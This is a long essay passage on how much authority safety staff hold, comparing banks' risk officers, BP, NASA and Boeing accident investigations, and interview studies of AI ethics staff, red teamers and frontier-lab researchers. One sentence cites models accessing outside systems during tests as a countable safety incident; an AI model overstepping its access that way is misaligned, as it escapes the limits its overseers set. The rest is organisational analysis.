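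For risk officers, the comparison around the threshold used banks with assets between $20 billion and $80 billion, and only 15 of Ellul and Yerramilli's 72 banks were that size in 2007. With so few banks, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They also couldn't tell from the filings whether each officer reported to the chief executive and the committee, as the law required. They therefore tested the effect of having a risk officer at all, and a powerful one might still make a difference.

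### What carries over to AI companies

A similar study of AI companies would fail for lack of data. Ellul and Yerramilli had 1,007 yearly observations of their index, and their estimates still varied widely. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and very few of those have an executive risk officer. If Anthropic had fewer accidents than its competitors, nobody could tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer was the reason or whether cautious founders had both created the post and prevented accidents in other ways.

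The outcome is also harder to measure at AI companies. Researchers studying banks could use the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 to see which banks had been taking dangerous risks. The worst accidents that AI safety staff worry about have not happened, and most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Researchers could instead count smaller incidents, such as models accessing outside systems during tests. But a company with a strong safety team may find and report more incidents, and so appear more dangerous than a company that doesn't check for them.

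The bank studies are more useful as a warning against judging a company by its job titles. The Dodd-Frank results give little reason to expect that merely creating the internal safety teams promised under the White House Accord will improve safety.

Licensing could plausibly happen at an AI company too. If the company has a large safety team, a product engineer who notices something odd in a model's behaviour may assume that the head of safety already knows, and not investigate it himself as he might once have done. A company could look for this by tracking how many problems product teams report themselves before and after it expands its safety staff.

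Safety thresholds also invite the agenda that Pernell describes. At Ruth's company, where the threshold is 5 practice networks, a cautious head of safety would worry about a model that breaks into 4, but one who saw her job as helping the company launch as much as the rules allow might treat the same result as a success. Her pay could affect which view she takes. Ellul and Yerramilli left shares and options out of their pay measure because an officer with a lot of variable pay may have little reason to restrain risk-takers, and AI companies pay their safety staff partly in equity.

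## Interviews with safety staff in engineering and AI companies

Safety staff interviewed in both engineering and AI mostly describe having few rights over decisions and relying on persuasion. Interviews can show this kind of influence more directly than the share price comparisons used to study banks, because a researcher can ask an engineer whom she calls when a project looks dangerous, what she does if her manager disagrees, and which arguments tend to work. But hardly any of the AI interviews were with people who study catastrophic risks at the leading companies.

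### Engineers who work around their jobs

Andrew Hopkins concluded from investigations of disasters, including the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, that decentralised companies filter out safety warnings. Balu's 2019 thesis, *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*, tested this idea by asking 30 professionals about their experience at nine companies in Australia's resources sector, which includes mining, oil and gas.

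Safety specialists at these companies typically couldn't meet their responsibilities within the roles their employers had defined, so they challenged the limits of those roles or found ways around them. For example, an engineer's job might be to advise a site manager about corroding pipes. If he keeps postponing the repair, she might phone a former colleague at head office who can raise it with the chief engineer.

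An organisation chart would understate this engineer's influence because it wouldn't show the phone call. But her influence would also be fragile, because her successor won't have the same former colleague to rely on, and the site manager may hold the call against her at her next appraisal.

Balu's findings partly support Hopkins. A company's structure affected how reliably its staff could communicate safety-critical technical details. But support from leaders, the company's management systems, and a specialist's personal credibility could also strengthen or weaken her influence. Two specialists with identical reporting lines could therefore have very different influence. That may help explain why the two facilities in Monteiro and colleagues' study responded so differently to a failed backup pump.

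A chief executive decides how to structure the company and shows staff which priorities to take seriously. Even if AI companies disclosed whom their heads of safety report to, outsiders would not know whether the chief executive supports a head of safety who objects.

Balu also found that people widely expected safety specialists to be personally persuasive, with "an ability to influence". This suggests that people in the industry had accepted that such specialists would have little delegated authority. If a manager ignores a sound warning, this expectation can also lead colleagues to blame the engineer for presenting it badly, without asking whether the manager should have been free to ignore it.

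Safety staff who warn about rare accidents have an especially hard time earning credibility. Suppose an engineer correctly says that a fault has a 5% chance of causing a major accident each year, and her manager doesn't fix it. There is an 86% chance that the fault will cause no major accident for three years, so she will probably look like an alarmist. A colleague who works on everyday injuries can show much sooner that his advice is good. An AI researcher who warns about a kind of disaster that has never happened has even more trouble earning credibility than the engineer.

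Balu studied how much influence people thought they had, which may differ from their actual influence. An engineer might credit herself with a repair that her manager had already planned, or never learn that her memo changed a budget. The study also averaged just over three participants per company, too few to measure how much each of the four factors matters.

### Advisers with little to decide

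The safety researchers David Provan and Drew Rae discuss the same problem in *How do safety professionals influence*, an episode of their podcast The Safety of Work. In Provan's experience, safety professionals make few operational or strategic decisions, apart from things like drafting policies. He mentions a 2003 suggestion that their ability to influence other people is as important to safety as any formal safety management system. If so, a company with excellent procedures could still be dangerous because nobody listens to its safety staff.

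Drafting policies gives specialists useful power, because a rule can constrain managers even in meetings the specialists don't attend. Staff who help write an AI company's danger thresholds have some of this power, but only until executives change the rules, as Anthropic's executives did in 2026.

Safety Labs by Slice's *Dr David Provan*, an interview about his thesis on the role of safety professionals, raises the possibility that they spend too much time on "safety work" and too little on the safety of work. Safety work is activity done in the name of safety, such as audits, training records and reports, while the safety of work is how safe the job itself is. People without authority may come to focus on safety work because they can finish a report without anyone's consent, whereas making a job safer usually requires a manager to change something. Similarly, an AI evaluator could write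 a long, careful report on every model without affecting any of their releases.

Specialists in software companies have found several ways to gain influence without authority. Ahlawat and colleagues describe earlier research in which security specialists built tools for testing code, hoping engineers would adopt them because they were easy to use. Others recruited enthusiasts inside product teams to try new practices. User-experience specialists, who study how people use a product, argued that designing for neglected groups would open up a new market.

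Safety staff can use these methods without formal authority over the product, but the product team still makes the final decision. Engineers can adopt a convenient tool and still ignore a warning that would delay a launch.

A higher rank doesn't necessarily help. Technology companies appointed chief privacy officers, who set up internal audits and dedicated engineering teams. But the legal scholar Ari Waldman concluded that the companies limited privacy staff's involvement with products so much that the staff's work ended up serving the companies' interest in collecting data. Other researchers disagree and credit the same officers with creating new privacy norms. Both could be right if the officers changed how companies handled data but not which data they collected.

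### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

AI ethics staff described similar difficulties in the early 2020s. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting companies. They worked on values such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Their companies ranged in size from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands.

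Colleagues were usually friendly to ethics staff. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Kate, recalled that everyone said they were happy to help. Problems began when ethics staff wanted product teams to act on their recommendations.

Power at these companies centred on launching products, so a recommendation that might delay a launch or take too much time could easily be ignored. The companies also rewarded staff using metrics tied to the financial gains from frequent new products. Ethics teams had no comparable figure for the scandals they prevented.

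Frequent reorganisations further weakened the influence of ethics staff, who depended on knowing who was responsible for a product and having that person's trust. They had to start again whenever the teams changed. A formal veto would survive a reorganisation better because it can be attached to a post. When OpenAI divided its Preparedness work among several teams, some safety staff could have lost influence in this way without losing any formal rights.

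Staff who raised concerns had so little support from their companies that they took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Four interviewees refused to be recorded because they thought it could endanger their jobs. Where leaders didn't support the work, ethics staff lacked the authority and resources to do it. Ali and colleagues suggest that some of these posts may have been symbolic from the start.

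Ali and colleagues cite research showing that Silicon Valley companies often settle matters through discussion and influence, with less regard for rank, so other staff often have to persuade people too. But informal decision-making probably favours whoever has the more concrete case. A product manager enters those discussions with a launch date and a revenue forecast, while an ethics specialist may be able to point only to a harm that hasn't occurred yet.

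In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors also reported having made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor would count towards that figure even if clients had followed most of her advice.

### Presenting ethics as compliance or quality

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed AI ethics staff in 2024 and distinguished between whether staff had persuaded their companies to adopt new practices and whether those practices changed any products. Staff often succeeded in getting practices adopted, but a large gap remained between the practices and the direction of the products.

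The researchers trace this gap partly to the staff's lack of authority. Ethics staff also depended on leaders' support and often disagreed with product teams about features and deadlines. It was unclear when a product team had to involve them. Counting a company's review procedures would therefore be a poor way to measure its safety staff's influence.

Besides presenting concerns as compliance or quality issues, ethics staff can use "piggybacking", which means attaching questions to a procedure the company already requires. For example, they might add a fairness checklist to the company's privacy review. The product team has to pass that review anyway, so the ethics staff gain some of its authority.

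But borrowed authority covers only certain subjects. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. A concern that is neither a legal problem nor a defect tends to go unaddressed, however serious it is. In 2024, that would have included most worries about catastrophic risk.

Laws such as California's SB 53 have given safety staff at the leading AI companies a stronger compliance argument. If a test result crosses a threshold in the company's published framework, the head of safety can tell the chief executive that launching without the required safeguards could be illegal. She can't make that argument if the result falls just short. The laws may therefore increase her influence over risks the company has already written down, but give her little help in getting it to act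 on new ones she notices.

### Red teams in China

Red teams can show executives a harmful output, which might seem to put them in a better position than ethics staff. In one survey, 98% of experts on advanced AI agreed that companies should take precautions such as assessing risks before deployment and using outside red teams. But experts can support this testing without agreeing that the testers should have a say in what the company does next.

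Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work on generative AI. The problems they identified included the marginalisation of vulnerable red teamers and harms to vulnerable users that nobody noticed until after deployment. They attribute such problems partly to resistance and inertia within organisations, and recommend red teaming throughout a system's development.

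The interviewees' lack of seniority may explain part of this. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Companies often give junior staff little say, whatever their job. A study comparing them with equally junior engineers on product teams could show how much of the problem was specific to safety work.

Ren and colleagues list only six participants as engineers, managers or red teamers inside technology companies. Others were university researchers, worked for independent testing firms or helped with government projects. The study also focused on harmful content and its effects on users, so its findings may not apply to staff who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Still, it is one of the few interview studies of people who attack generative models for a living, and it suggests that they may be ignored even when they have concrete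 evidence of harm.

### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent overview. It reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 on "responsible AI" work, a broad term that includes fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Each study involved people working in industry.

Much has improved since the earlier studies, in which a company might test for unfair results only because one employee cared about the problem or the press had exposed it. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe specialist posts, regular tests and standard documents. Some employees now have performance targets that include documentation, which gives them the kind of measurable result that the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study lacked. In one of the reviewed studies, 26 practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023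 had noticed a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

Support from companies has improved much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than developing AI systems. Many teams were understaffed and had to work within product teams' timelines and budgets, which sometimes left time for only superficial checks. Leaders frequently resisted staff advice that would cost money or delay a launch.

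These conditions can reinforce themselves. In some studies, practitioners reported that colleagues avoided responsible-AI work and chose jobs with better resources. If the most capable people leave a field, executives have less reason to listen to those who remain.

The review shows that the complaint is common across countries, roles and years, but it can't show what share of safety staff would make it. The interview studies in the review had 27 participants on average. Even if only one in ten practitioners felt that their company neglected the work, a study of that size would have a 94% chance of including at least one of them. The figure of 120 studies therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of companies, or of staff, have this problem.

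Most of the evidence consists of what people told researchers. The review includes 106 interview studies, but only three studies in which researchers observed and questioned people as they worked, and two with controlled experiments. Practitioners may blame their company for failures that had other causes, such as a lack of expertise, which the review also found to be widespread.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies that qualified for the review. Microsoft has an interest in how people see responsible-AI work at large technology companies. But the findings on organisational support are unflattering to such companies, so this interest did not obviously soften them.

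According to the review, practitioners try to win support from leaders with four main arguments:

- the work need not take much effort
- it protects long-term profits and the company's reputation
- customers are asking for it
- current or future regulations require it

Regulation is especially persuasive at companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. Even a law not yet in force can help, because executives begin preparing for it. Customer demand can also help: in two studies, work on explaining AI systems' outputs gained support once customers asked for it.

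None of the four arguments depends on the harm itself being bad, so someone who wins a budget with them may lose it the next year if customers want something else. Deng and colleagues also warn that vague laws can encourage companies to create committees and paperwork without changing what they do. They compare this with the growth of human resources departments after the United States passed anti-discrimination laws. Courts came to treat companies' procedures as evidence of good conduct, even where little else had changed.

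Some researchers have proposed boards to review risky AI projects, much as ethics boards review medical research. Deng and colleagues found that such boards were fairly rare and often lacked clear authority. They recommend that companies make someone explicitly responsible for the results of responsible-AI work and give that person "explicit decision authority" and a way to escalate concerns. This is a sensible response to the complaints, but it is largely untested because hardly any of the studies compared outcomes with and without such authority.

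### Access, timing and patrons

The engineers and the AI ethics staff had different problems reaching decision-makers. In Hopkins's account, engineers have to get their warnings past managers above them who have commercial priorities. Ethics specialists more often have to approach product teams that don't report to them and may have no clear duty to involve them. A direct line to the chief executive would help engineers most, while ethics specialists might gain more from a rule that product teams must consult them by a certain date.

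Formally, safety staff at some leading AI companies have better access than either group. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendations to leadership, and Anthropic's board receives the internal criticism of each Risk Report. Most of the ethics staff in these interviews would have had neither arrangement, so their experience may not apply to evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic. However, the interviews also show that written procedures can have little effect on products.

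The two fields also differ in timing. A refinery runs for decades, so an engineer who loses an argument this year can try again next year, though each time she will compete with that year's production targets. AI staff usually have to make their case before a particular launch. Changes take less work early on. A product team might need two days to drop a risky feature from a plan and three weeks to remove it from a finished product, so the same objection will meet much more resistance in the final week before launch.

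Recent studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe companies considering fairness earlier in a project, sometimes while teams are still deciding what to build. Alignment researchers can also get involved early, since their work affects training. Evaluators have less opportunity to do so because they can't fully test a model before it exists. They can test unfinished versions, but they will always find some problems late. A company that wants evaluators to have real influence therefore has to leave enough time before each launch to act on bad results.

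In both fields, staff without authority depend heavily on a senior person who supports their work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop that a company's AI governance officer ran with eight colleagues during paid working hours. The chief technology officer and other leaders made the time available and supported the work needed to implement the results. Without their support, she might have had to ask her colleagues to take part as a favour.

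A patron can also withdraw support, lose an argument or leave, and the safety specialist then has much less influence despite having the same knowledge and job title. Outside evaluators have a similar weakness. As Deng and colleagues point out, they aren't fully independent because the company that commissions an evaluation controls its terms.

Engineers in hazardous industries have one advantage over AI safety staff, because an outside regulator may be able to shut a plant down, as one did in Monteiro and colleagues' study. An engineer can point to that possibility even if nobody senior supports her, and executives can't dismiss the regulator. AI staff have begun to gain something comparable in Europe, where the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market. How much this helps depends on whether executives expect the Commission to use that power.

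### A gap at the leading AI companies

No study published in 2026 appears to have asked many catastrophic-risk researchers at the leading AI companies how much say they have over releases. Deng and colleagues call for research on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because these companies' speed and the high stakes may create different working relationships. They also note that most existing studies cover older kinds of AI.

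The closest study is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven research scientists at leading AI companies and four who used to work at one. Most of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Participants discussed deployment mainly by predicting what companies would do. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could greatly help with AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons for expecting companies to keep the models internal were that a release would help competitors and that companies would need their limited computing power for their own research. Those who expected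 a release mostly cited the need for revenue and investment.

These answers suggest that many researchers see deployment as a largely commercial decision, but they don't show that safety staff have no influence over it. A researcher might expect commercial pressure to decide whether a model is released, while safety staff affect its safeguards or delay it by a month. Field and colleagues weren't trying to find out whether safety staff have this kind of influence.

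For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people in universities and companies who develop safety benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems. The participants described how hard it is to get people to agree on whether an output is safe, and to know whether test results will hold once a system is in use. The study is about methods, but these difficulties also affect authority. If two qualified raters disagree about a result, an executive who wants to launch can choose the opinion that favors launching. The disagreement makes the evaluator's information softer, in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

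Frontier AI researchers are hard to interview. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Field and colleagues invited 182 and also interviewed 25. An AI safety researcher who could lose valuable shares as well as her job has even more reason to stay silent about an argument with her chief executive.

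It isn't clear which way the choice to be interviewed biases the results. People with a grievance may be keener to talk, and researchers whose advice is usually followed may think they have nothing to report. Both would make safety staff look weaker than they are. But those who have suffered most for objecting may be the most afraid to talk, which would have the opposite effect. Companies can affect the answers too. In *Engaged AI Governance*, the researcher was also the participants' colleague, and there were too few of them for her to guarantee complete anonymity. She told them that refusing to take part would not affect their jobs, but some may still have been careful about what they said.

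A better study would start from particular launches. Researchers could choose ten at random, separately ask the evaluator, the product lead and the executive what changed and why, and compare their answers with the messages and test reports from the time. If an evaluator remembered winning a three-week delay but the messages showed that late computer chips had caused it, the researchers would not count the delay as influence. They would also find cases in which an executive took an evaluator's advice without telling her.

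## Accident investigations in engineering organisations

Accident investigators can gather some of the evidence that a study of safety researchers' authority would need. They can obtain emails, budgets and maintenance records, question people separately, and work out who knew about a danger and what happened when they raised it. But they investigate cases where something went wrong, so they rarely meet the safety staff who prevented an accident.

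Investigators of disasters at BP, NASA and Boeing found people inside each organisation who had seen serious signs of danger but either lacked the power to act or didn't use it. The investigators mostly recommended giving specialists more independence. The results have been mixed. BP and NASA each had a second disaster after setting up a central safety office.

### BP's Texas City refinery, 2005

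On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid spilled from a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

The refinery's process safety manager understood this kind of danger. A year earlier, the manager had co-written an article on three accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, which warned that the number of days lost to injury is a poor measure of process safety. At Texas City, the manager and four coordinators led the hazard studies and oversaw 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year, an average of more than one per person every working day.

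The process safety manager at the BP refinery did not report to the site leader. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, the manager reported to a health, safety and environment manager who knew little about process safety and whose bonus scheme had only one safety measure, for personal injuries. The process safety manager also had no reporting link to the corporate vice president for safety. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP, had a central process safety group under a senior vice president. BP saved money by dismantling that structure after the merger.

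Hopkins's account of warnings that fail to reach the top fits only part of what happened next. In 2002, a new site director thought the refinery's equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. After more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years, the study warned of a possible major accident. Executives in London received it, and one asked how the site had got into such a poor state. That October, BP's refining leadership told its site leaders that the business was in financial "crisis mode" and had to curb spending. The warning had reached people with the authority to act, but they gave more weight to costs.

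Other warnings were lost in reporting. Three major accidents killed three people at Texas City in 2004, but the refining division's annual report to BP's chief executive did not mention the accidents and praised "real advancements" in safety. Staff at several levels had combined figures from different sites before the report reached him.

The process safety staff also had little influence over managers' pay. They tracked overdue inspections and unfinished repairs, but BP left these figures out of its bonus schemes. In the refinery's main scheme, cutting costs counted for 50% of the bonus and safety for 10%, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate.

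BP required senior managers to sign a checklist before a restart, confirming, among other things, that everyone who wasn't needed had left the area. Following this rule might have saved lives, since most of the people who died or were injured had no need to be nearby. But nobody carried out any of the steps for this restart, and a required signature offers little protection if work can start without it.

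The clearest case of successful resistance came from a line manager. In 1999, BP told its refineries to cut costs by 25%, and the leader of one refinery thought the full cut was unsafe and refused to make it. He could refuse because he had authority over the site, while a process safety manager could only have advised him to refuse.

After the explosion, BP set up and paid for an outside inquiry, as the Chemical Safety Board had urged. The inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), became known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker. It found process safety experts scattered across at least seven parts of the company, which produced "a number of weak process safety voices". The three executives who made the most important decisions about the refineries were also responsible for budgets and production. The panel wanted a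 senior process safety leader to take part in those decisions.

The panel that reviewed BP's safety practices wanted an independent monitor to report to the company's board every year for at least five years, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) called for a director with expertise in process safety. By 2025, the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the case, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). That figure includes recommendations to regulators and industry bodies as well as BP, and it measures whether they responded adequately, not whether accidents became rarer.

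### BP after Deepwater Horizon

BP had a central Safety and Operations function by the time the Baker Panel reported, but the panel found it unclear how the function's responsibilities differed from those of two other corporate groups. Three years later, on 20 April 2010, an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

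That evening, BP's supervisors and the drilling contractor's crew had misread a pressure test that indicated the well wasn't sealed, and accepted the result. They had the authority to stop work, but BP did not require an independent specialist to approve the result. BP had a central safety function, but it had little influence over the people running the well. *Safety culture or safety behavior?* quotes Hopkins as saying that BP's safety experts "had very little power" before the accident and answered to commercial managers.

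BP went further in its next attempt, creating a Safety & Operational Risk function in September 2010 with authority to intervene in any of the company's technical activities, according to SHP's *BP launches new safety unit* (2010). The function would place its own experts in exploration projects and refineries, and audit whether those operations followed common standards. Its head, Mark Bly, would report directly to the chief executive. BP also promised to review how it rewarded performance.

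The campaign group Consumer Watchdog was unimpressed, pointing out in *BP Safety Chief* that Bly was already the company's vice president for safety and operations. Having run the weaker office, Bly may have known which powers it had lacked, but an outsider might have found it easier to criticise decisions made before 2010.

BP's annual reports give some support to Hopkins's claim that this design worked. The company's count of tier 1 events, the most serious leaks and other process safety failures, fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. The combined total for tiers 1 and 2 fell again in 2018, according to Oil & Gas IQ.

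However, other things changed over the same period. BP sold two of its five American refineries in 2013, along with many other assets, and a smaller company has fewer leaks. A chief executive who had just seen an accident threaten the company's survival would probably have spent more on maintenance under any structure. A better test would compare leak rates at sites that already had the new experts with rates at similar sites still waiting for them, but Hopkins's evidence doesn't include this comparison.

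The function also didn't prevent every serious accident. In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at a refinery BP ran in Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) drew on its investigation of that fire in its twenty-year review of Texas City. Toledo was one of the two refineries whose staff gave the Baker Panel the most negative answers about safety in 2006. By the time of the fire, a central function with strong powers had existed for 12 years, but one accident can't show whether it had made accidents less likely.

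Reforms can also wear off. Hopkins told Kerin that a disaster big enough to threaten a company does change it, but that the company tends to return to its old ways as memories fade and people move on. In a 2010 question to BP, ProPublica said that BP's Alaskan subsidiary had moved its safety oversight team to a lower tier of management and ended the team's direct line to the subsidiary's president soon after Tony Hayward became BP's chief executive in 2007. BP didn't answer. If ProPublica was right, BP weakened one safety team's reporting line within a few years of Texas City.

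### NASA and the space shuttle

NASA set up an independent safety office after the Challenger disaster, but still lost Columbia. This is the best-documented case of such an office failing to prevent an accident.

On 27 January 1986, the night before the shuttle Challenger was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against flying. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, and they didn't want to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. One of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching.

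Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers found that nobody had told the senior officials in charge of the launch about the argument. Nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the discussion either. At the centre that managed the boosters, those staff worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

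On the commission's advice, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. On an organisation chart, this looks much like the structure Hopkins recommends.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but mission managers dropped the request. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling this decision wrong and close to irresponsible, but didn't send it. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard.

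The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety office had been independent mostly in name. The shuttle programme and NASA's regional centres still paid for most of the safety work, and headquarters had no direct authority over the staff who did it. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam strike but said little. Managers also reversed the burden of proof by wanting engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, which the engineers couldn't do without photographs. A head of safety at an AI company faces the same disadvantage when a launch will go ahead unless she objects convincingly.

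The board recommended a technical authority, a group of engineers outside the shuttle programme who would be responsible for its technical requirements. Only they could allow exceptions. They would also decide which events counted as abnormal and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

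NASA now has three such authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. A programme manager still runs each project, but needs the relevant authority's agreement to depart from its requirements or to accept a remaining safety risk. The people who will bear the risk, such as the astronauts, must also consent. AI companies have no obvious equivalent to this consent, because most of the people at risk from a dangerous model would be members of the public.

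Anyone at NASA who strongly disagrees with a decision can also register a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and their recommendations, and send this to the next level of management. The dissenter receives the decision in writing and can appeal again, ultimately to the administrator. This procedure would have given Rocha a recognised way to object, but he would still have had to decide to use it, and his case shows how hard that can be for an engineer.

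In June 2006, soon after the new arrangement began, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded objections to launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off another part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Technical authority at NASA is therefore strong against a programme manager but doesn't bind the head of the agency. Unlike before the Challenger launch, though, the objections reached the person who decided, and he had to overrule them openly.

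In 2024, thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule malfunctioned as it carried two astronauts to the space station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home, but NASA could not establish how likely the thrusters were to fail again, so it sent the capsule back empty. The capsule landed safely. Accident investigators rarely study cautious decisions like this one, which was expensive and may or may not have saved lives.

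### Boeing's engineers who work for the regulator

Some Boeing engineers have more formal authority than any of the specialists at BP. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, can't check every part of a new airliner, so it lets selected company employees do some of the checking on its behalf. These engineers, called unit members, can decide whether a design meets FAA rules. Boeing can't simply carry on without their approval, but it employs them and controls their careers.

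The weakness of this arrangement became clear after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee found cases in which engineers who represented the FAA had raised a concern inside Boeing but never told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, conducted during the MAX's certification, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure from managers, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

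The FAA's own specialists were not paid by Boeing, but they did not always prevail either, because they lacked authority within the agency. Some of them thought the MAX's rudder cables needed better protection from engine debris, but FAA managers sided with Boeing.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that banned company managers from interfering with unit members, required the FAA to approve each new member, and gave members FAA advisers they could talk to directly. The law also required an expert panel to examine the safety culture at Boeing and other manufacturers that certify their own aircraft.

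The expert panel published its findings on Boeing in February 2024, seven weeks after a plug filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its unit members, and the experts thought this had reduced the opportunities to interfere with or punish them. But they found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine whom the company lays off first. They also found that employees were unsure which of several reporting systems to use for a safety concern, and that senior managers and other staff saw the safety culture differently.

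A unit member who refuses to approve a design may be punished subtly. She may keep her title and her authority to sign off designs, but get a small pay rise the next spring and never learn whether her refusal was the reason. Appraisal within the specialists' own function, as Hopkins proposes, would help with this. It would offer less protection against layoffs, which usually follow from decisions about the whole company's costs.

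Since then, the FAA has returned some of the authority it took from Boeing. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, it let the company resume issuing certificates that each new 737 MAX and 787 is fit to fly (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The review covered production and quality systems, so it provides some assurance that finished aircraft match their approved designs, but it doesn't address the panel's concern about how Boeing treats an engineer who objects to a design.

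The Transportation Department's inspector general has opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### Powers that recur in the remedies

The table compares the main reforms across four powers. The 2007 row lists what investigators proposed for BP, and the other rows list what each organisation did.

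| Reform | Independent line | Protected money | Power to approve or block | Route for appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA after Challenger, 1986 | Head of safety reports to the administrator | No, programmes and centres kept paying | Weak in practice | Confidential reporting scheme |
| BP after Texas City, 2007 | Senior process safety leader, and a monitor reporting to the board | Not a main proposal | A part in major decisions | Better incident reporting |
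| BP after Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Head of safety reports to the chief executive | Own expert staff | Can intervene in technical work | Up the function's own line |
| NASA after Columbia | Authorities outside each programme | Funding from outside the programme | Must agree to exceptions and safety risks | Formal dissent, up to the administrator |
| Boeing after the 737 MAX | Partly separate managers | No, Boeing pays | Can refuse approval on the FAA's behalf | Direct contact with the FAA |

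An independent reporting line for safety appears in every row of the table. It is the easiest reform to announce, because a company can redraw its organisation chart in a day. NASA had one for 17 years before the Columbia accident, and the investigators concluded that it had made little difference while the shuttle programme controlled the money. A safety office that depends on a programme for its budget has a reason to avoid conflict with that programme's managers, whoever the head of the office reports to.

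Protected budgets are rarer, perhaps because they cost more. Among the AI companies' safety frameworks, Anthropic's comes closest, because it requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to see that safety work is funded. But that duty is weaker than a budget the product side can't cut. For an evaluator, a protected budget would include a guaranteed share of computing power, because she can't run her tests without it.

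Sign-off failed in three different ways. At Texas City, managers skipped the checklist. At Thiokol, a vice president signed when McDonald wouldn't. At Boeing, the right people signed, but some were worried about their careers. For a signature to matter, a company would have to make the launch technically impossible without it, name the only people who can give it, and protect them afterwards.

BP had a confidential telephone line for raising concerns, but most hourly workers whom the Baker Panel interviewed had never heard of it, and others doubted that it was anonymous. In 2005, the year of the Texas City explosion, the line received two process safety concerns from BP's five American refineries.

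### The problem with studying only failures

Thiokol's engineers lost the argument over Challenger partly because of how they presented their data. They showed NASA only the flights with damaged O-rings, which included both a cold launch and a warm one, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The link to temperature became clear when the Rogers Commission later added the flights with no damage. Of 20 flights at 66°F or above, only three had damaged O-rings, while all four flights at 63°F or below did.

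Accident investigators who study only organisations that had accidents risk blaming a structure that is merely common. Suppose 90 refineries have their safety specialists report to the site manager, 10 have them report to someone independent of the site, and each refinery has a 5% chance of a major accident in the next decade whichever structure it uses. On average, nine in ten of the accidents would occur at refineries where the specialists report to the site manager. Someone who read only the accident reports might blame that structure, although in this example it made no difference.

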